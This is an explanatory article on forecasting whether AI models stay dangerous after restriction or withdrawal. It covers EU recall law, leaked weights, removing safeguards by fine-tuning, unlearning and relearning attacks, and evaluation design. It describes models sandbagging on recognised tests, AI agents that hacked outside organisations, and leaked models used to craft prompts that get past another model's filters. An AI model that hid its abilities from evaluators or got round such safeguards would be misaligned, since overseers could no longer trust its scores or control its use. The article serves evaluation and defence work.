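# Predicting Which AI Systems Remain Dangerous After Restriction or Withdrawal

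## What restriction and withdrawal remove, and what can survive them

Developers and governments sometimes restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or take it off the market, because it can do something harmful, such as break into computer networks or help someone culture a pathogen. Predicting which systems remain dangerous afterwards means estimating how likely it is that somebody can still use that ability, through the same system or by other means, and how soon. The question gained practical importance in 2026, when Claude Fable 5, a model built by the US company Anthropic, was suspended in June and European Union powers allowing regulators to ask a developer to withdraw a model took effect in August. No published method appears to have a record of making such forecasts accurately for AI systems. The closest parallel is the long effort to predict which criminal offenders will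 reoffend, but the two problems are only partly alike.

### Weights, safeguards and who holds them

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does what its makers want. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model, modify it and pass it on without help from the company that trained it.

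Users of a hosted model never have access to those files. They send requests to servers that the developer or an authorised provider runs, and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files for anyone to download. Özcan and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from open-source software, because many developers who publish weights hold back the training data and the code. Outsiders cannot reproduce such a model from scratch, but they can run it and retrain it, which is enough for misuse. Some arrangements fall in between. Anthropic gave only selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies access to its Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

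A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from using an ability it has. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Neither measure removes the ability. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) acknowledge in a footnote to *Deployment corrections* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people's ratings of answers guide further training, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability behind them.

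Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, can undo that steering. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal for anyone who holds the weights. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

### The range of measures

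O'Brien and colleagues drew on incident response in cybersecurity to set out what a developer can do when a deployed model proves dangerous. Their table lists twenty measures in five groups. The mildest measures restrict who can use the model, either by blocking some users or by admitting only those on an approved list. The second group limits how much people can use it, such as by capping requests per hour. The third reduces what the model can do, for instance by filtering outputs that look like malware or viral genomes, or by limiting how much text it can process at once. The fourth bars high-stakes uses or disconnects the model from outside tools. The last group is shutdown. The developer can pull the model from the market, cut power to the machines that host it, decommission it by destroying the associated data and equipment, or forbid redeployment until independent reviewers approve.

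Only three of the twenty measures act on the weights: trying to train a capability away, producing narrower versions for single applications, and decommissioning. The other seventeen change who can reach the model, how often, or with what tools, but leave the model itself unchanged. Access is often what matters, but a forecaster who hears that a developer has "removed" a model should ask what happened to the weight files.

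Companies do sometimes shut a model down completely. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither model was available long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be slower to pull models that many customers have built on.

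### What European law means by withdrawal and recall

In ordinary usage, restriction limits who may use a system, or what it will do, while it stays in service. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall disables or takes back what people already have. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines withdrawal and recall. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, describes recall (point 16) as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to deployers, meaning those who use it for non-private purposes. Withdrawal (point 17) is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall is still legally a recall even if it brings back no copies.

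*Article 93* allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, a condition that the clause on withdrawal and recall does not include.

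Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for an AI system, but Article 93 applies the words to a model, and neither defines "restrict". This matters little for a hosted chatbot. But when thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, it is hard to tell what would count as recalling it, because there is no service to switch off. The power also has a territorial limit. "Making available on the market" covers supply on the Union market, so a developer could apparently comply in full and still serve the rest of the world.

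The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which may prove important. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

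The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 11 September the Commission had hardened its tone, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise recall in public in connection with actual incidents.

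Two procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, matter to a forecaster. Article 5 lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, on a prima facie finding of infringement, so a ban on supply may come before anyone has carefully measured what the model can do. Article 6 lets the Commission reopen a closed case when measures prove ineffective or when the systemic risk from the model changes significantly. The drafters evidently foresaw that measures might fail, but Article 6 gives no criterion for deciding when one has.

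### Four routes by which a capability survives

A capability may survive restriction or withdrawal by four routes. The restricted system may still have it, behind a safeguard or on the developer's own disks. Other people may still have copies of the system. Someone may rebuild the capability by training a new model, fine-tuning an existing one, or using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs until it acquires similar abilities. Users may also switch to an unrestricted system that has the same capability (substitution). A developer largely controls the first route, has some say over the second, and has very little say over the other two.

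How much each route matters depends on how the developer released the model.

| | The system still has it | Copies remain | Someone rebuilds it | Another system supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes, unless the developer destroys the weights or truly trains the ability away | Few holders: the developer, its hosting companies, possibly a thief | Takes large resources, or many saved outputs to train on | Depends on what rivals offer |
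| Model shared with selected partners | Yes, and partners who keep access can use it | Depends on whether partners received weights or only access | As for a hosted model, with partners' saved outputs as a head start | Perhaps no equal at first, if the model was ahead of the field |
| Open-weight model | Yes, and any holder can strip the safeguards | Many, and nobody has a full list of them | Hardly necessary while copies circulate | Other open models, and hosted ones with weak safeguards |
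| Add-on file for an image model | Only in combination with the base model | Many, because the file is small | Cheap for anyone with the base model and example images | Other add-ons, or a base model that needs none |

Switching off a hosted model is the simplest case, but even then the capability usually survives. The developer keeps the weights, may keep using the model internally, and may bring it back. If the weights leaked, the model would immediately become open-weight. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one company's leak defeats another company's safeguards. Someone leaks the weights of a strong model belonging to Company B. Users then have the leaked model devise prompts that get past the filters on Company C's more capable hosted model, though those filters had worked until then. C can't patch the holes fast enough and has to cut off all access. A forecast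 about one system can therefore fail because of another, even if the forecaster tested the first system well.

For selected partners, the effect of withdrawal depends on what they received. If they had access only through the developer's servers, the developer can close their accounts, leaving them only saved outputs. If they hold weights, the developer depends on its contracts and the partners' security. Regulators can also add to the number of holders. The Commission's July rules allow it to demand access to weights for an evaluation. When it was seeking access to new models in May, a journalist asked how it would keep that access out of the wrong hands, and The Decoder reported that the spokesman gave no specifics.

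Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Taking down the original download page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect the copies people already have. Licence terms offer little help. The same report cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly banned. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because they consider its restrictions largely unenforceable for such models.

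The add-on file, which hobbyists often call a LoRA after the training method that produces it (low-rank adaptation), holds a small set of extra weights. A user loads it alongside a large image model so that the model draws a particular person, style or kind of scene. The file does nothing without this base model, which provides most of the ability and usually stays available because it has many innocent uses. Deleting one add-on therefore removes little that a determined user could not quickly replace.

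Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The capability to generate them is not enough on its own. Whether the maker of a base model breaks the ban may depend largely on whether loading an add-on counts as a significant modification. The Commission has also questioned companies through which people find or obtain such tools. On the ban's first day, it sent questions about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated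 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Is this system dangerous, and does removing it help?

People often confuse the question of whether a system remains dangerous with the question of whether removing it makes the world safer. To answer the first, a forecaster looks at the system and its copies. To answer the second, the forecaster also considers rebuilt and rival systems, and what the people who wanted the capability do next.

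The answers can come apart in both directions. A hosted model that its developer has shut down but kept on disk is as capable as ever, and the shutdown may still prevent a great deal of harm, because the people who would misuse the model cannot reach it. Conversely, a developer could destroy every copy of its model and prevent nothing, if an equally capable one is free to download. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. (The usual term for what a system adds beyond the available alternatives is marginal risk.)

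Removing a model can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown may break products that customers have built on the model, which could lead to deaths in some industries, and may drive those customers to competitors. If the competitors are less careful, the world may be worse off.

Confusing questions about the system with questions about the world leads to bad arguments on both sides. Withdrawing a model can still keep it from people who lack the skill or patience to find a copy, so the continued availability of its weights doesn't make the withdrawal pointless. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model isn't dangerous because equivalent models exist, when those models are just as dangerous.

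### Writing a scorable forecast

An answer to "Is the model still dangerous?" can later be marked right or wrong only if the question specifies the capability, the class of user, the date and the evidence that will determine the answer.

In an invented example, a developer withdraws a hosted model, M, on 1 March 2027 because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. A forecast of whether this capability will survive elsewhere needs a measurable threshold, such as working exploits for at least 10 of 40 flaws in a fixed, private test set, because "cyber capability" is too vague to score. The forecast also needs to specify the class of user, because a lone amateur, a criminal group with professional programmers and a state agency would get very different results from the same model. The hacking incidents behind the EU's investigation suggest a further class, the developer's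 own AI agents acting without an outside user. Finally, the forecast needs a date, because without one its author can always ask for more time and a prediction of survival can never be proved wrong.

The vague question then becomes four, one for each route:

- On 1 September 2027, will an evaluator whom the Commission appoints, working with M as its developer then holds it and with a week for fine-tuning, pass the test?
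- By that date, will a named security firm that searches a fixed list of public repositories and forums every week find files that match M's weights?
- By that date, will anyone outside the developer release a model trained on M's outputs, or otherwise built to reproduce M, that passes the test?
- On that date, will two programmers with no security training, given 40 hours and any other model then on public offer in the EU, pass the test?

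The second question is worded to cover only what a search finds, because nobody can prove that no private copy exists. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that M is gone. The first question depends on access, since outsiders cannot test a model that is off the market. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 European authorities still had no hands-on access to the most advanced models. The July rules give the Commission a way to demand it. The forecaster should also settle beforehand that if the evaluator never gets access, the question lapses and counts neither for nor against anyone.

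Separate probabilities for the four questions are more useful than a single overall judgment. If the first is high and the second is low, protection should focus on the developer's own servers. If the fourth is already close to certainty, guarding M's weights will do little to improve safety.

Judging whether the withdrawal itself helps requires two forecasts, made before the decision, of how much harm of a stated kind will occur by the date if the developer withdraws M and if it does not. Only one of those conditions can come true, so one forecast will stay unscored however carefully its author words it.

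## Testing what a restricted model can still do

An evaluator with access to the restricted model and permission to attack it can test whether a capability survives there more directly than they can examine the other three routes. If a developer reports that the model now refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, that figure describes how it responds to people who ask plainly. The figure is of little use for predicting what happens when people retrain the model, alter its weights or search for wording that gets past its training, which a forecast also has to cover.

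### Refusing a task and being unable to do it

A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may have the explanation in its weights, or may never have learned it. The user gets no explanation either way, but the difference matters if someone tampers with the model. Fine-tuning can quickly undo a refusal, but to teach the model something it never learned, someone must supply the missing material.

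Evaluators therefore need to test a model both with its safeguards on and with them off. The first set of tests, which includes outside filters such as the new classifier on Claude Fable 5, shows what an ordinary customer of a hosted model can get. The second shows what a thief or rogue employee could get, or anyone if the weights are public. The second set matters far more for an open-weight model, because one skilled person can strip the safeguards and share the altered model with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

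Developers of open models have often published only the first set. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed about their open models. Meta mentioned evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but didn't give methods or results. Alibaba reported a brief safety test, and DeepSeek reported none. As far as the reviewers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried removing the safeguards before testing.

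### The order of the test

An evaluator starts by choosing proxy tasks, since nobody can ask a model for a weapon and then test it. Much of the research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, but someone who can answer them probably also has a good deal of dangerous knowledge. Cybersecurity also allows more direct tests, such as "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system.

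The next step is to test the model with its safeguards on, measuring separately how often it answers correctly and how often it agrees to answer. If the evaluator marks refusals as wrong answers, the score will understate what a capable model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by checking which of the four answer options the model assigns the highest probability, even when its most likely reply would have been a refusal.

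The evaluator then removes the safeguards and repeats the measurements. Trying more than one removal method helps, because some methods damage the model. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Editing the weights directly left quality almost unchanged. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning could mistake the damage for a lack of capability.

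The last factor is the effort that recovery took, in data, computing time and skill. Many more people can recover a capability that takes an afternoon's training on a rented machine than one that takes a specialist team months. In the example of model M, the evaluator had a week for fine-tuning and could have reached a different answer with more or less time.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two measurements into one score, which they call effective dangerous capability:

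effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × rate of compliance with harmful requests

The safety gap is the score after removing the safeguards minus the score before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its score is the product, 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% and accuracy stays at 70%, the score becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the safety gap is 0.63. The entire increase comes from higher compliance.

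Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of the questions right. At 95% compliance it would score about 0.24, so a score of 0.24 doesn't mean that a model has a quarter of some dangerous ability.

In the Llama 3 family, which Meta publishes as open weights, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Removing safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it made the models much more compliant. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The original Llama-3.3-70B, unlike the others, was already fairly compliant.

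The gap also widened with model size. Scores rose with safeguards off but stayed roughly flat with them on, because the larger models kept refusing despite having more knowledge. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest model was about as safe as the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their exact values. The accuracy figure comes from harmless questions, while the compliance figure comes from a separate set of harmful questions written by a language model, with responses graded by an automated judge. Multiplying the two figures assumes that a model answers harmful questions as accurately as harmless ones. If it is less accurate on harmful questions, the score overstates the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. They also studied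 only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards.

### What unlearning changes in a model

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model rather than train the model to refuse requests, so a developer who could show that it works would have a much stronger claim to have made the model safe. The developer assembles a "forget set" of material the model should lose and a "retain set" of material it should keep. In one common approach, the developer trains the model to assign lower probability to the text in the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training, while training it normally on the retain set. Another approach, called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, whenever the text is hazardous.

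Both approaches change the weights, but changing weights doesn't necessarily erase the information stored in them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines erasure strictly. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a developer has truly removed this fact, the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation, if the true year had been 1949. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, no method can recover the answer from the weights.

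Early evidence suggested that unlearning fell well short of this. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rephrasing a question, or first showing the model a few worked examples, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance, so a user could undo the unlearning by accident. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues in which accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7% without any retraining, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, mostly obscures knowledge.

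### Relearning with held-out questions

One way to test for hidden knowledge is to retrain the model on the forgotten material and measure how quickly its accuracy recovers. However, a good score after retraining doesn't show whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it afresh. The number of training steps doesn't show this either. Deeb and Roger point out that, without a reliable baseline, nobody knows how many steps would indicate new learning rather than hidden knowledge.

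Their solution is to retrain the model on some facts and test it on others. They choose independent facts, so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, and have the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on a random four fifths of the facts and ask it only about the remaining fifth. Retraining on the date of one event can't teach a model the date of an unrelated event. If the model can give the second date anyway, that date must still have been in the weights, and the retraining must have weakened a general tendency to suppress such answers.

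The argument depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with a list of invented names and random birth years. They retrained a model on four fifths of the list, which it had never seen before, and its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They also filtered the WMDP questions, because many of the original questions draw on the same information.

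The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge the model had acquired in its original training, this rate was at least 88% for every method tested on Llama 3 8B, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. Guessing inflates the rate somewhat. If the original model scored 66% and the unlearned one 58%, the rate would be 88%, but measured from the 25% expected from guessing, about 80% of the knowledge would have come back.

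Unlearning worked better on the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Facts that a model picks up late and superficially seem easier to remove. Researchers often test unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of made-up authors whose details the model learns by fine-tuning shortly beforehand. Good results on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge of pathogens that a model absorbed from a huge body of text.

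### A comparison of existing defences

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues published a broader comparison of ten published defences, most of them unlearning methods, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They used models that other researchers had already released, mainly versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B. They retrained each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, tested it on another 255, and counted the training steps it took to exceed 60% accuracy.

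At the most effective training setting, nine of the ten defended models passed 60% within about 20 to 70 steps, and the tenth, which was trained on filtered data, took about 126. An undefended Llama model took about 10. The defences slowed the attacker, but the delay hardly matters to anyone with a suitable computer.

The results depended heavily on the training setting. At the gentlest one, most of the defended models were still below 60% after the allotted 510 steps. A team that tried only that setting could have honestly reported that most of the defences worked. Rosati and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations had often searched too narrowly.

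Their comparison is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that the knowledge had been in the model all along. The undefended model also improved, from 48% to over 60%, so part of the gain must come from new learning or from practice with the question format. The training and test questions are also likely to overlap, because the 1,275 biology questions outnumber the 785 questions on all subjects in Deeb and Roger's filtered set. This may not matter to a forecaster, since the person misusing the model gains the capability whether training uncovered it or taught it.

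Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence that makes ordinary fine-tuning wreck the model. They prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size, and that the same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. They consider such measures useful against accidental misuse and careless users, but do not claim that they would stop a determined attacker.

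Resistance to relearning counts in an unlearning method's favour only if the model still works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lost its effect quickly, with accuracy on the forgotten material rising by 27 percentage points after modest retraining, and a variant of RMU did slightly worse. Some other versions regained very little, but only because the unlearning had already ruined them for general use.

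### Stronger claims for newer methods

Two recent papers claim much greater robustness, and both propose an explanation for why earlier methods failed. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that ordinary unlearning disrupts representations shared by many facts instead of those specific to the fact being removed. When a model unlearns that Paris is the capital of France, it also becomes less able to recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because both facts rely on general representations of capitals and countries. In their example, the effect on the Madrid fact was 84% as strong as the effect on the Paris fact. An attacker who retrains the model on related material repairs the shared representations, which also restores the "forgotten" fact.

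CIR is designed to leave the shared machinery alone. Before each update, it identifies patterns of activity common to many texts and removes them from the calculation, so the update acts mainly on what is specific to the unwanted fact. Sondej and Yang stop unlearning as soon as the model's loss on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rises by 0.1%. In their experiments, unlearning within that limit survived retraining, whereas retraining usually reversed any that went beyond it. Deeb and Roger had allowed accuracy on the retain set to drop by up to 5%, which may be one reason so little of the unlearning they tested lasted.

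Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. Like Deeb and Roger, they attacked the model by retraining it on separate facts from the same field. They report that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These multiples make CIR's effect sound larger than it is, because the competing methods barely lowered accuracy.

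*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) offers a related geometric explanation. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's internal activity, and the paper reports that unlearning mainly changes these dominant directions. Retraining restores them first, often by more than 90%, and barely affects the many minor ones. The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective so that unlearning changes the minor ones instead.

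They tested MCU with the same held-out design, alone and combined with CIR. The table shows their results on Llama-3.1-8B for one base method, which disrupts the parts of the model thought to store facts. Each pair of figures gives the percentage accuracy after unlearning and after relearning. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Facts tested | Original model | Base method | Base method with CIR | Base method with CIR and MCU |
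|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6 | 27.3, then 55.8 | 20.2, then 37.2 | 25.9, then 31.6 |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0 | 29.9, then 58.8 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 22.8, then 26.4 |
| Years of historical events | 68.4 | 27.0, then 51.5 | 32.7, then 39.4 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

With CIR and MCU combined, biology accuracy after the attack was barely above guessing, and the model's general knowledge was almost intact. The results also give CIR some support from a second team. MCU did little without CIR, and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions returned to 52.0% when only MCU was added to the base method. The combination was also sensitive to tuning. At one setting, biology accuracy recovered to 36.7%, higher than with CIR alone. Xiao and colleagues report that adding MCU also reduced relearning in two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

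These are the best results so far. They don't contradict the February comparison, because Rosati and colleagues included only methods whose modified models were publicly available, and so didn't test CIR. But the results are narrow. Sondej and Yang removed a few hundred facts, and they estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more, drawn from specialist material that would itself be dangerous to publish. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on relearning and left jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, to later work.

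Papers from the following months report mixed results. *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) reports that an addition to existing unlearning methods reduced how much forgotten material a small Llama model recovered after both hostile and innocent retraining, on both WMDP and TOFU. *BLADE* (August 2026) presents a method that scores very well immediately after unlearning but does worse once someone retrains the model on the forgotten material. For now, when a developer says it has unlearned a capability, forecasters should assume the capability is recoverable until a hard relearning test suggests otherwise.

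### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A developer can filter hazardous documents out of the training data to avoid having to remove the knowledge from the model later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If the filter works, the model has no hidden hazardous knowledge for an attacker to uncover, so the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

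The filtered model was the slowest to relearn in Rosati and colleagues' comparison. At the strongest setting it eventually passed 60%, but it took roughly twice as many steps as the slowest unlearned model. At the next strongest setting it had reached only 48% by the last step. It started at 41%, well above guessing, so the filter may have let some relevant knowledge through, or the model may have inferred answers from ordinary biology. The comparison is also loose because the filtered model came from a different base model.

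Filtering training data helps little once a dangerous model exists. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat the original training because the datasets are so large. A developer who has just withdrawn a model could use filtering only for its successor. Even then, a user who has the missing documents can paste them into the prompt, and the filtered model can use them.

### A developer attacks its own model

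Before it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges. They aimed to make the model as capable as possible in these areas, which is harder than removing its refusals.

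The retrained model did worse in both fields than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its risk framework calls for stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. On most of the biology tests OpenAI ran, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

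The study is a good template for forecasts about open weights because OpenAI based its case for release on what the model could do without safeguards. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the safeguards holding, and Rosati and colleagues later found those of gpt-oss-20b very easy to undo by fine-tuning. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and computing power, so its failure to reach High capability is more informative than an amateur's would be.

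The result still warrants caution because OpenAI designed the tests, set the threshold and wanted to release the model. It also dates from August 2025, and anyone who kept the weights can apply training methods and tools that appear later, so the worst case may become worse than the one measured at release.

### What a failed recovery leaves open

An evaluator who recovers a capability has shown that the model can do at least that much. When an evaluator tries and fails, the best score obtained is still only a lower bound, because someone else may have better data, more time or a better idea. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own test has this limit. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, even though the model still contained them all.

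A failed attack is more reassuring when the attack was strong. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares attackers who have different material. Some unlearned models looked robust when the attacker retrained them only on material they were meant to keep, but most of the forgotten content returned when the attacker also had some of that content. One training set-up recovered nothing from any model, whatever the unlearning method, so it can't be used to tell good defences from bad ones.

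As a hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster is initially 90% sure, given the poor record of unlearning, that the knowledge is still in the weights. Suppose a strong attack exposes hidden knowledge 90% of the time, and any attack fails if the knowledge is gone. After one failed strong attack, the probability that the knowledge survives is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%. If the attack exposes hidden knowledge only half the time, the probability after a failure is still about 82%. The evaluator should therefore first try the same attack on a model known to contain hidden knowledge, to find out how often it works.

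Deeb and Roger built such a model by teaching it the invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge still had to be in the layers that unlearning hadn't changed. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. They caution that hiding may work differently when nobody has deliberately set it up.

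### When a model underperforms

A model may score below its real ability even if nobody has tried to make it forget anything. The most common reasons are that the evaluator writes poor prompts, gives the model no tools or too little time, or damages it while removing its safeguards. A determined user will keep working on these problems for weeks, which an evaluator with a deadline may not have time to do.

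A more troubling possibility is that the model holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer who wants a restriction lifted could train a model to do badly on tests it can recognise. A model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it, if it can tell a test from ordinary use and its training has rewarded low scores on dangerous tasks. Deeb and Roger's experiment with an artificial model showed that a model can score low while hiding an ability, and that retraining can expose the ability. But their experiment tested recall of birth years, and the same method might not expose a model that withholds skill at a long and complicated task.

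Some precautions take little effort. The evaluator can fine-tune the model briefly on tasks similar to the test and look for a sudden jump in performance that so little training couldn't explain. Keeping the test questions private makes the model less likely to recognise them. The evaluator can also compare the model's dangerous abilities with its harmless ones. If a model writes excellent software but fails at simple security exercises, the evaluator should look for other explanations before concluding that it is safe.

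### From test scores to harm

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient but crude measure. Sondej and Yang found that some WMDP questions are easy to guess without the relevant knowledge. Among 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven questions. The samples are tiny, but the difference suggests that some apparent recovery of knowledge comes from practice at guessing. Sondej and Yang also found that one version of their method stopped a model from producing a harmful answer but left it able to pick that answer from a list, which an attacker would not have.

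Scores can also understate the danger. Deeb and Roger's method works for separate facts and doesn't extend easily to skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent pieces. But people often worry about skills, especially in cybersecurity. A model that has forgotten every fact in a test might still find a flaw in unfamiliar software by reasoning about the code.

The exploit-writing test proposed for model M comes closer to the harm because it measures the skill directly. But it leaves out the defenders who notice intrusions, and the attacker's need to choose a victim, stay hidden and profit from what they find. The gap between the test and the harm is larger in biology, because a correct answer doesn't supply the materials, equipment or practical skill that laboratory work requires.

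## Finding the copies that remain

An evaluator who has tested one copy of a model knows what every identical copy can do, but still has to find out who else has one. The evaluator needs to know whether a working copy survives outside the developer's control and whether the kind of user named in the forecast could get it. A copy that survives only on a private hard drive is no use to an amateur who doesn't know its owner, while anyone can use a public download link.

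### Listing the possible holders

The forecaster goes through each way the files could have left the developer and asks who received the weights themselves, on what terms, and whether those recipients have since deleted their copies.

| Possible holder | Where to look | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Storage and backup records, policy on retired models | Employees' private copies, versions saved partway through training |
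| Cloud providers that run the model | Contracts, lists of data centres and accounts | Old backups, disks that nobody has wiped yet |
| Partners | Agreements showing whether they received weights or only access | Copies they passed to contractors |
| Downloaders | Logs and counts from the original page | Anyone who got the file from another downloader |
| Mirror sites and archives | Searches by hash, file name or old address | Private stores, files with meaningless names |
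| Makers of modified versions | Uploaders' statements about which model they started from | Versions whose makers don't say |
| Thieves | Intrusion reports, leaked files | Thefts that nobody has noticed |

The list of who still has a copy should include companies that run other people's open models and charge for access, since their customers can keep using a model after its original page is gone. It should not include customers who only sent requests to a server. Closing a site that hosts finished images and videos, such as MrDeepfakes, does not remove the models that made them.

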